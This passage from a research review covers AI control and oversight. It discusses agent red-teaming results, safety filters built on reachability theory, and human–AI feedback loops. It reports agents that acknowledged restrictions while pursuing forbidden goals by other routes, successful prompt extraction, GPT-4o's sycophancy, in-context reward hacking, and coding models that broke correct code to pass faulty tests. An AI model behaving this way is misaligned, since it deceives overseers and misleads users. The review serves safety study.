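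The agents given the tasks were built on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model plan and use tools, and ran GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. SafeSkills adds publicly available safety instructions to the agent, and AutoSkills adds a mechanism that chooses which skills the agent uses. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent continued towards the forbidden result.

| Tasks | No added safeguards | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
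|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

SafeSkills prevented failure in about 45 more tasks out of 900. Attempts to extract hidden prompts and private settings succeeded about 60% to 63% of the time in all three versions. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and added a warning, then pursued the forbidden objective another way. A reviewer who read only the agents' messages could have thought the restriction was working.

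Li and colleagues treat these rates as a measure of failure to yield, but the rates combine two problems. An agent counts as failing if it keeps planning after a stop signal or if it gives harmful help in response to a deceptive request. The second is the ordinary problem of models that attackers can trick. Isolating the effect of a stop signal would require running each task with and without one. The headline rates also leave out the second half of the definition, whether the agent remains useful when nobody is trying to stop it.

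The agent received the control condition as part of a written task, so the experiment tested whether it obeyed written instructions. An operator can end the agent's process, and a filter can replace unsafe actions, whether or not the agent obeys. The results are a good reason not to rely on written stop commands alone, but they do not show that operators were unable to stop 63% of the agents.

### Steerable by whom

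In ControlBench, an agent fails if a clever prompt makes it abandon its restrictions. The same behaviour counts as a success in a reachability test like Bhargava and colleagues', because a prompt produced the target output. The gradient method they used to search for prompts came from earlier work on prompts that make models produce objectionable content.

Suppose one model follows 99% of all instructions, whoever sends them, and another follows 95% of its overseer's instructions and 5% of an attacker's. A test that counts only successful steering ranks the first model higher, although the second is much safer. Evaluators need to report the rates for overseers and attackers separately. They also need to test what happens when both act at once, because an overseer's stop command is of little use if the attacker's next message cancels it.

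In control terms, the overseer supplies the control input and the attacker supplies a disturbance. The overseer needs inputs that keep the system safe whatever the attacker sends, and sampling prompts from a single source cannot measure whether such inputs exist. Soatto and colleagues concluded that an adversary could steer a controllable bot towards any state, but that designers could change how the bot samples its words so that it turns away before it reaches a dangerous region, much as a robot avoids an obstacle.

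That safeguard works if the designers control the sampling and the attacker controls only the prompts. Activation feedback gives the provider a similar advantage as long as outsiders cannot access the network's internals. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can reverse the limits and use the same formula to make the model more hostile.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that stronger controls raise the question of who may interrupt or override an AI. If Nadia tells her assistant to stop all transfers and its provider sends a message telling it to resume them, the assistant needs a rule for whose instruction to follow. It also needs a way to check who sent each message, because an attacker who can pose as Nadia would have all of her control.

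## Safety filters for conversations and agents: theory and tests

An assistant that checks who sent each message still relies on its own judgement to refuse a bad one. A safety filter moves that decision outside the part of the system that pursues the task. It checks each action the AI proposes and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set, which is the set of states from which some course of action can avoid failure indefinitely. Engineers already use such filters on aircraft, walking robots and self-driving cars. Bajcsy and Fisac extended the method to interactions between a person and an AI in general, including plain conversation.

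### From needs to a failure set

In their mathematics, a person's values are the objective and her needs are constraints, so no amount of savings can make up for Nadia losing her home.

The AI can respond only to failures that it infers, so the filter uses an inferred failure set F, which contains the internal states in which the AI assesses that a failure may have occurred. In this section, z stands for the AI's internal state alone.

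Bajcsy and Fisac describe four sources for F. Designers can write rules that apply to everybody, or rely on the common sense a model has learned from its training data. A user can state a personal need, such as a severe allergy, and the AI may infer other needs from her behaviour. As evidence that models have this common sense, they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI tells a child to make popcorn in a covered bowl, and GPT-4 pointed out that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal.

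### The safe set and a shopping cart

An action can break no rule and still make a later failure unavoidable. A car that accelerates towards stationary traffic has not hit anything yet, but soon no amount of braking will be enough. The safe set therefore has to look ahead:

Ω = { z : some AI policy keeps the system out of F at every future time, whatever permitted policy the person follows }

The AI needs one policy that works against everything the person might do within the bounds that the designers have set on her behaviour.

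Suppose Nadia's assistant is about to pay for groceries. The cart holds items of £20, £20, £20, £10 and £10, her budget is £45, and the shop lets the assistant remove up to two items before checkout. The assistant fails only if the final total is above the budget.

| First removal | Total afterwards | Best final total | Margin under the budget | In the safe set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A £20 item | £60 | £40 | £5 | Yes |
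| A £10 item | £70 | £50 | −£5 | No |

Removing a £10 item brings the total closer to the budget, but the assistant then has one removal left and can get the total no lower than £50. A guardrail that checked only the immediate result of each action would allow the removal, and the mistake would not show up until checkout.

### The value function

To calculate the safe set, Bajcsy and Fisac use a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative exactly when z is in F. For the cart it is the budget minus the total at checkout, and some large positive number before then, when nothing can fail. The value of a state is the smallest margin the interaction will ever reach if the AI acts as well as possible and an imagined opponent makes the worst permitted choices on the person's behalf:

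V(z₀) = max over AI policies, min over human policies, of the smallest ℓ(zₜ) at any time t

The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. A single failure makes the result negative, however well everything else goes. By contrast, an agent like Hutter's adds up its rewards, so high rewards at some times can offset low rewards at others.

The value also satisfies a recursive equation, the Isaacs equation, which relates each state to the next:

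V(z) = maxₐ minₕ min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] }

The AI chooses action a, the opponent chooses the person's response h from the permitted set, z′ is the AI's next internal state, and E averages over what the AI might observe next. The cart example is small enough to solve by hand, working backwards from checkout. At checkout, a £40 total has a value of 5 and a £50 total has a value of −5. With one removal left, the assistant takes the better option, so the £60 cart has a value of 5 and the £70 cart has a value of −5. At the start, the assistant can choose between those two carts, so the starting value is 5.

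Now suppose Nadia can add one item after the last removal. If the designers assume the item costs at most £5, the starting value falls to 0, which is still safe. If they allow for a £10 item, the same groceries give a starting value of −5, and no sequence of removals is safe in the worst case.

Because the recursive equation averages over observations, it can count an unsafe cart as safe. Suppose Nadia adds nothing, but the shop may add a delivery charge of £0 or £8, each with a probability of one half. The best final total is then £40 or £48, and the margins of 5 and −3 average 1, so the equation counts the cart as safe although it will exceed the budget half the time. To match the definition of the safe set, the equation would have to use the margin for the worst observation instead of the average margin.

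### The filter and its theorem

A human–AI safety filter has three parts:

- A **fallback policy** that tries only to avoid failure and ignores the task.
- A **monitor** that checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe after a proposed action.
- An **intervention rule** that lets the action through if it passes the check and otherwise substitutes one that does, such as the fallback's own choice.

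If the assistant proposes removing a £10 item, the monitor finds that the fallback could then reach only £50, so the intervention rule removes a £20 item instead.

By Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem, the filtered system never enters F if the monitor rates the starting state as safe under the fallback policy. This holds for any task policy and for any human behaviour within the assumed bounds. The guarantee holds because the fallback has a safe way forward at the start, and the filter preserves one at every step. An action passes the check only if the fallback will still have a safe way forward afterwards. If the action fails, the fallback takes the next step itself and stays on its safe path.

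A poor fallback is acceptable, but it makes the filter more restrictive. For example, a fallback that always removed the cheapest item would end at £60, so the monitor would reject the starting cart even though a safe course exists. Solving the game exactly gives the best possible fallback and monitor, and the resulting filter restricts the task policy only as much as safety requires.

### What the guarantee covers

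The theorem holds for any task policy, so it does not require the AI to have good intentions. This would be a remarkable result for a general-purpose AI if the other conditions held, but each of them is hard to meet.

The filter avoids only failures that the AI can recognise. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the user, so the system stays outside F during a real failure. Their filter also uses the same internal state as the task policy, so it misses any fact about Nadia that the base model's representation leaves out.

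The guarantee also lapses if the person goes outside the assumed bounds, for instance if Nadia adds a £30 bottle of gin.

The AI's model of how the interaction unfolds must also be accurate, because the monitor uses it to check whether the fallback will work. For a robot arm, engineers can derive much of this model from physics. Nobody has equations for how a person responds to a paragraph of advice, so a neural network has to learn the model instead. Bajcsy and Fisac expect this to limit designers to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which do not rule out very rare disasters. They also want a filter that unauthorised parties cannot remove or alter, which matters most if the AI itself might try.

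*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that in practice a filter needs up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds, corrective actions that are actually available, and a backup for when the filter's calculation fails.

### Tests with driving, shopping and advice

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a filter of this kind, called ReGuard, for agents that read and write text. They started with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The training signal was the outcome in the simulated world, such as the distance to an obstacle, instead of a label on the text. The training produced a monitor and a fallback policy together, but it left out the imagined opponent. ReGuard learned to respond to the simulator's fixed behaviour, so the experiments do not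 test protection against the worst permitted human.

In the driving test, a car moves at a constant 10 metres a second past two obstacles. Every half second the model receives a written description of the car's position, heading and distances to the obstacles and road edges, and it answers with a letter for left, straight or right. The table shows the results when each system drove the whole way.

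| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter trained with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained to copy that filter's actions | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
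| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the filter that had access to the true state, and some of its failures probably began from positions where no steering could have prevented failure. The untrained models are a weak comparison because they had no practice at the task, GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning, and all of them are far behind the models of late 2026.

ReGuard's true-negative rate, the most important number for the theorem, was 0.56. Of every 100 proposed actions after which its own fallback would fail, the monitor caught 56 and approved the other 44. Its true-positive rate was 0.99, so it almost never blocked an action unnecessarily. The theorem requires the monitor to always judge correctly whether the fallback can recover, but Pandya and colleagues explain that it overestimates the fallback's ability to do so.

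Another experiment used ReGuard as a filter around other language models that were driving. The same trained filter worked with base models of several sizes and gave the highest success rate with each. The main alternative was a version of LlamaGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe outputs, which the team retrained for driving. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which a real car at speed cannot do.

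Pairing LlamaGuard with a separately trained recovery policy barely helped, even when that policy alone could drive nearly as well as the best filter. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise only actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then recovery was often impossible. A monitor has to warn early enough for the particular fallback it is paired with to recover.

The shopping test resembles Nadia's cart, with a budget of $50 and five removals. ReGuard succeeded on seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o, while its base model succeeded on five (62.5%). A difference of two carts is too small to establish an improvement. The task is also easier than it sounds, because the best strategy is to always remove the most expensive item, which a few lines of ordinary code could do.

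In the advice test, the AI gave a driver written advice instead of steering. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, stood in for a human driver. In one version, it had no special instructions. In the other, it followed only advice that sounded urgent and otherwise did something different from what the adviser suggested. Each cell gives the success rate, then the failure rate.

| Advice | Ordinary driver | Driver who heeds only urgent advice |
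|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% / 54.7% | 26.4% / 67.8% |
| From ReGuard, when its monitor detects danger | 64.2% / 25.4% | 41.6% / 57.1% |
| From the untrained base model, at every step | 82.4% / 16.6% | 42.9% / 56.7% |
| From ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% / 15.1% | 53.3% / 46.5% |

ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, taken from the filter with access to the true state, and described the driver's attitude to urgency. The test therefore measured only whether ReGuard could phrase the advice persuasively. For the ordinary driver, training added only 2.5 percentage points.

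The ordinary driver did about 20 points worse when the monitor controlled the timing of advice than with constant advice, even though the monitor gave advice at 62% of steps. This is consistent with the driving results, in which the monitor overestimated what it could still correct.

With the simulated driver that responded only to urgent messages, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capitals. Its margin measured distance to obstacles, so nothing in the training discouraged exaggeration. A filter that chooses words by their effect on a real user's behaviour could be manipulative even while it keeps the user safe. The test also gives little evidence of how people respond to constant urgent warnings, because the driver was a language model told to obey them.

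Pandya and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. They suggest that statistical methods could certify a filter after training, and acknowledge that the approach needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes. Such simulators exist for cars and shopping carts, but not for most of what a general-purpose assistant does.

### Looking ahead inside a model

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies the same theory to a language model's activations. Its method, BRT-Align, is designed to forecast whether the rest of a response will become offensive, whereas the kind of activation feedback described in the previous section corrects a reading that is already out of range.

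The state z is the activation vector for the latest token at the network's 20th layer. A separate classifier defines failure as text with at least a 50% probability of being offensive. A small network learns V(z), the lowest margin that the response will reach if nobody intervenes. The correction u is then

u = 0 if V(z) > α, and otherwise the change ε, with ‖ε‖ ≤ R, that gives the highest V(z + ε)

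where α is a safety threshold and R limits the size of the change. The program finds ε by trying random changes. Responses with a high enough value continue untouched.

Across five open models, the version that learned from whole responses warned of offensive text 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, early enough for a program to intervene but not a person. For Llama2-7b, it correctly classified 98% of the offensive responses and 75% of the harmless ones. Those rates would still produce many false alarms. In one dataset, where 14% of Llama2-7b's responses were offensive, the monitor would flag about 139 of the 141 offensive responses in every 1,000, along with about 215 harmless ones.

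The method made between 54% (Falcon-7B) and 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive. It did better than two earlier control-based methods and ran faster. The same classifier defined failure during training and graded the results, so the experiment could not detect harm that the classifier misses. In one example, Llama2-7b began to describe a rape, and steering changed the continuation to a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". This answer met the filter's constraint but was useless. Karnik and Bansal report some loss of coherence and list misinformation and encouragement of self-harm among the problems they did not test.

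The reachability analysis is also narrower than its name suggests. It assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, whereas most deployed chatbots sample. V describes where a single response is heading and does not account for a user's replies.

### Using a language model to predict consequences

If no simulator exists, a language model can make the predictions. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate computers. In one example, an agent upgrades Python for a project, which then runs, but the upgrade breaks other services that depended on the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict the immediate and later effects of each proposed action and to judge whether they would violate a written policy. If they would, the agent has to reconsider. Chen and colleagues report over 97.6% safety performance on two benchmarks.

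SafePred has a monitor but no verified fallback. It prompts the agent for new proposals a limited number of times, and the published procedure ends without an action if none passes. Such a system can reduce harm, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Later experiments found a much less consistent benefit. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models with and without a rule that blocked actions whose predicted consequences were unsafe. The table shows a score out of 100 for following safety rules in office-style digital tasks, and the share of simulated household tasks that the agent was confirmed to have completed safely.

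| Model | Digital tasks: without → with blocking | Household tasks: without → with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking helped every model with the digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. Blocking also used about six times as many tokens on the digital tasks and three times as many on the household ones. *DreamGuard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail with a learned world model, also lists heavy computation per action as a weakness of using language models to look ahead.

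Zhao and colleagues then examined the predictions themselves. Because most actions are harmless, a model could be accurate overall yet miss many of the dangerous ones. For example, if 95% of actions are harmless, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but detects no dangerous actions. Predictions of safety violations also got substantially worse over longer horizons, where they are most important for a filter.

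Surprisingly, some of the safety gains remained after the team deliberately corrupted the predictions. The interruption itself probably helps, because it makes the agent reconsider its action whatever the warning contains. This effect is useful, but it differs from the mechanism in the theorem, which works only if the predictions are right. Even when the team verified the prediction for a single action in a sandbox, violations occurred later in the task. Removing a £10 item from Nadia's cart would also pass such a check.

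### How pessimistic should the filter be?

A filter designed for the worst case can be too restrictive to be useful. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a child who asks an AI how to prepare food. If the AI says to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, so a filter should change the wording to "a microwave-safe bowl". This works if the assumed bounds on the child's behavior rule out ignoring the instruction. If the bounds allow that, no recipe is safe and the filter blocks them all.

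Bajcsy and Fisac agree that an AI that always followed the fallback policy would be overcautious, so their filter intervenes only when a proposed action would leave no safe way out. They also propose using generative models to predict what a particular person might plausibly do in context, so that the bounds exclude far-fetched behaviour without excluding what unusual people might do. They expect the assurances to improve over time, because these models improve as AI does.

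The first answer reduces the number of interventions but does not help when the safe set is tiny, as it is for the child who ignores instructions. Predicting people better enlarges the safe set, but the guarantee then depends on the predictions. Engineers can bound an aircraft's thrust from its design, but there is no comparable physical limit on what people do after a conversation.

### A filter with human drivers

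The best evidence on how people experience a safety filter comes from car racing. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 83 people in a realistic racing simulator at Princeton University. The driver takes the place of the AI's task policy here, because the filter checks and corrects the driver's steering and pedal inputs.

Of the participants, 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which does nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then takes over completely. Another 29 drove with a gentler filter, and 25 had none. The gentler filter chooses the action closest to the driver's own that satisfies

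Q(x, u) ≥ 0.7V(x)

where V(x) is the safety value of the current state and Q(x, u) is the value after action u. The value can therefore fall by at most 30% per step. From 10 it can drop to 7 and then to 4.9, but it cannot go below zero, so the corrections begin early and grow firmer near the edge.

The team proved that, with an exact value function, such an action always exists and the car never leaves the safe set. In practice, they used a neural network that took more than three weeks to train. The filter was not safe enough when it relied on the network's values alone, so they restricted it to blends of the driver's action and the fallback's.

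Drivers with the gentler filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. The filter intervened earlier and more often than the last-resort one (30.3% of driving time against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's inputs less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the gentler filter were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers, and it was higher than that of drivers with the last-resort filter, even though that filter leaves people more freedom in theory by intervening only at the last possible moment.

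The difference in collisions with the other car was not significant. Oh and colleagues did not treat that car as a worst-case opponent, because it could always swerve into the driver, and a filter that guarded against this would have made overtaking impossible. Their filter therefore gave no guarantee against collisions.

Each participant also drove for five minutes without assistance before and after the main session. In the final drive, average lap times got worse in both filtered groups but continued to improve in the unassisted group. The differences were not statistically significant, but Oh and colleagues suggest that drivers may have come to depend on the filter and learned less about driving.

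## Evidence from people and AI influencing each other

In a feedback loop, the AI's outputs change what people believe, want or do, and that change affects the AI's later outputs. The racing study had no such loop because nothing the drivers did changed the filter, though the filter may have changed them.

Many studies measure only how AI affects people, and a one-way effect can look like a feedback loop. If Nadia feels closer to her assistant every day, the assistant may be adapting to her, or she may be getting used to it. Researchers can separate these explanations by preventing the assistant from adapting, for example by erasing its memory each night, and checking whether she still grows closer to it.

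### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

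A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose Nadia asks whether to buy the £250 coat. The primary signal scores an honest answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are

honest: 7(1 − w) + 5w = 7 − 2w

flattering: 5(1 − w) + 9w = 5 + 4w

The flattering answer wins once w is above one third. Nobody has to decide that the model should flatter people.

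OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results. Those users seemed to like it, so the company released it despite the testers' doubts. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same sensor used in the training, so users' liking for agreeable answers could raise the score in both.

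The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early usage and feedback that the behaviour was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Two feedback loops affected GPT-4o's behaviour. The training loop measured ratings and adjusted the model's weights, which moved its behaviour further from what OpenAI wanted. This loop was slow, with only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. OpenAI's staff formed a faster loop, which measured early usage and adjusted first the prompt and then the model. It corrected the deviation within about five days of the start of the release, helped by the availability of a working earlier version.

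This is good evidence of feedback through training, because people's reactions to the model's answers changed its later answers. People's existing liking for agreement is enough to explain what happened, so the episode is not evidence that the model made its users want more flattery, which would have made the problem grow with each update.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would also test for sycophancy before releases and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block them. The tests are the more reliable remedy, because a model can influence its users' long-term satisfaction as well as their short-term feedback.

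A year later, Anthropic's classifier still detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

### A small bias passed through an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main one, 50 people viewed 100 sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression in each set was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" slightly too often. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these answers. A new group of 50 then judged 300 sets, seeing the network's answer after giving their own each time. In a parallel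 version of the experiment, people took the network's place.

| Share of sets judged "more sad" (correct share: 50%) | Chain with an AI | Chain of people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| The network, or people, after seeing the first group's answers | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| Last group, before seeing anyone else's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| Last group, average while seeing them | 56.3% | 51.5% |

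By the final block of trials, the people working with the AI chose "sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the AI's answers for the same faces, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying its answers.

The network amplified the bias because people's answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels, 53% "sad" and 47% "happy". The faces didn't help predict these labels, so the network could do best by always answering "sad", and it did. When they added the same 3-point bias to otherwise accurate labels, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

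In the main experiment, the bias rose from 3.1 percentage points in the first group to 15.3 in the network, and it was 11.4 in the last group's final block. One pass therefore multiplied it by about 3.7, while the chain of people did not amplify it. The bias would keep growing if later passes did the same, though growth would have to level off because the bias cannot exceed 50 points. The experiment measured people's influence on the network and the network's influence on people, but it did not close the loop, because the last group's answers never trained another network and each stage used different people.

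People changed their answers 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11.3% when another person did. Part of the difference came from whether the answers were labelled as an AI's or a person's. When Glickman and Sharot presented the AI's answers as a person's, the share of "sad" judgements reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it rose to 54.6%, although correctly labelled human answers had produced no such rise.

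The same kind of learning can reduce errors. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with a biased algorithm shifted their estimates towards its bias. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. People who underestimate a biased AI's influence have less reason to correct for it.

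A third experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the financial managers it drew. After seeing these pictures, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. The effect was one-way, since the participants' choices did not change the generator.

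People can correct their reliance on an AI if they learn whether it was right. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who were told this after each conversation came to rely on good and bad assistants to different degrees. Without this information, repeated use made no difference, and the assistants stayed highly persuasive whether or not they had been helpful. Nobody will tell Nadia whether much of the advice she receives was correct.

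### Loops inside a single task

An AI's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay fixed, because the results of its earlier attempts enter its context and shape the next one. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gave an early controlled demonstration. In its main example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter retrieves its own earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity. The loop measures engagement and adjusts the wording with a delay of one round of posting, and toxicity grows because nothing in the loop measures it.

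The name comes from reward hacking in training, where a model learns to exploit flaws in the signal used to score it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats both training and use as vulnerable to reward hacking. During use, the reward may be a user's stated objective, another model's score or feedback from the environment.

Optimizing for an imperfect measure of quality can lower true quality even without repeated attempts. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and an imperfect reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method is prone to the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for a broad class of such methods, true quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection gets stronger. It also offers a way to find when to stop.

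*COBALT* (2026) tests whether a coding model will keep a correct program when it receives incorrect feedback. The model can edit its own code but not the tests, so if a faulty test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5, the model can pass only by making its correct program wrong. Even the latest models of early 2026 often did this, much as a thermostat with a broken thermometer heats a room that is already at the right temperature. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

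These are cases of feedback because the experimenters supply the signal and can see it change the next output. But the coding loop contains no people, so it provides no evidence of how users would react to the drift or whether they would stop it.

### New model versions and the range of people's ideas

A much slower loop arises because developers train new versions of a model on data from people whom earlier versions have influenced. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench existing beliefs, including false ones. They support this with a theorem, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

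The theorem concerns one AI and N − 1 people who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes her own noisy measurements. The AI combines the people's reported beliefs, each with weight λ₁, and announces the result. Each person then combines the announcement, with weight λ₂, with her own measurements. She treats the AI as an independent source although its answer already includes her opinion, so she counts her own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from her inflated confidence.

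Each trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by both weights is at most 1, everybody's estimate converges to the truth. If the product is above 1, the probability that everybody's estimate converges to the truth is zero, because copies of the early evidence multiply exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, too slowly to correct the errors from the first few rounds. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so the group locks in a false belief even though everyone discounts what they hear by 89%.

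This makes lock-in look almost certain for a product with millions of users, but the result depends on how the weights change with group size. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to lower their trust as groups grow. If the AI gave each person a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would be λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to treat the AI's announcement as more reliable than the AI presented it as being. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

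In the simulation, a small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that summarised their views and reported the summary to them. On all four topics, the group's opinions finished near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. But the people received no new evidence, and because one model played every part, its own biases may have caused some of the agreement.

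The real conversations came from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through another website. Qiu and colleagues arranged the ideas in people's messages in a tree and scored how far apart two randomly chosen ideas usually were, from 0 if the ideas were identical to 1 if they were all unrelated. In a tree of a million ideas, the score is 0.5 if two ideas typically share a branch containing a thousand.

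If the loop exists, diversity should turn downwards when a new version arrives, because the new version has learned from more recent human data. On the main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, this happened at all three version changes with enough data. The other results were mixed:

- Over the whole period, the diversity of these ideas fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.
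- Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

A change in who uses a product could produce the same pattern, for instance if a new version attracted more programmers. The analysis of the most active users reduces this worry because it compares each person with herself, but a new version could still have led the same people to use it for different tasks. Versions also differ in many ways besides the age of their data, and OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The data fit a one-way effect of new software about as well as they fit a feedback loop with a delay of several months.

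### Weeks of conversation

Several recent trials followed people who talked to an AI repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tests the return path most directly. In it, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, so what people said changed how it answered the next day. A second group's chatbot had a fixed profile from a survey, and a third group's had no information about them.

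Each day, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated exposure explains the growth without any feedback. However, personal disclosures per conversation increased by about 0.25 a day with memory and 0.16 without it. This may reflect a feedback loop in which a chatbot that remembers more leads people to tell it more, which gives it more to remember. The effect was small, and it came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons.

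Exposure can also change what a rating means. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's activations to make it more or less eager to form a relationship. Their two trials included 3,534 people, and 2,028 of them talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder about ending the conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions.

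A developer who trained on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later. Waiting for later ratings would correct this error but lengthen the delay in the training loop. Continued use would be a worse measure, because people who keep coming back may have become attached to something they enjoy less.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 participants for three weeks. People who talked to a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. The sycophantic AI group did not spend less time with other people. The AI's history was reset after every conversation, so it could influence participants over the three weeks but could not adapt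 to them.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. According to the review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic answers made users trust, prefer and depend on the AI more, and made them less willing to repair conflicts. If developers train on such preferences, as OpenAI did in 2025, people and the AI influence each other in a feedback loop. Separate studies support each link in this loop, but nobody has followed the same people and the same model through all of it.

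A loop can also run through the user's choices while the AI stays the same. A good conversation makes Nadia more likely to take her next problem to the assistant, so she has more such conversations and fewer with her friends. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the first step in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT about randomly assigned topics for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The table shows how many said they would choose AI for discussing personal issues.

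| Assigned topic | Before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Anything the user liked | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

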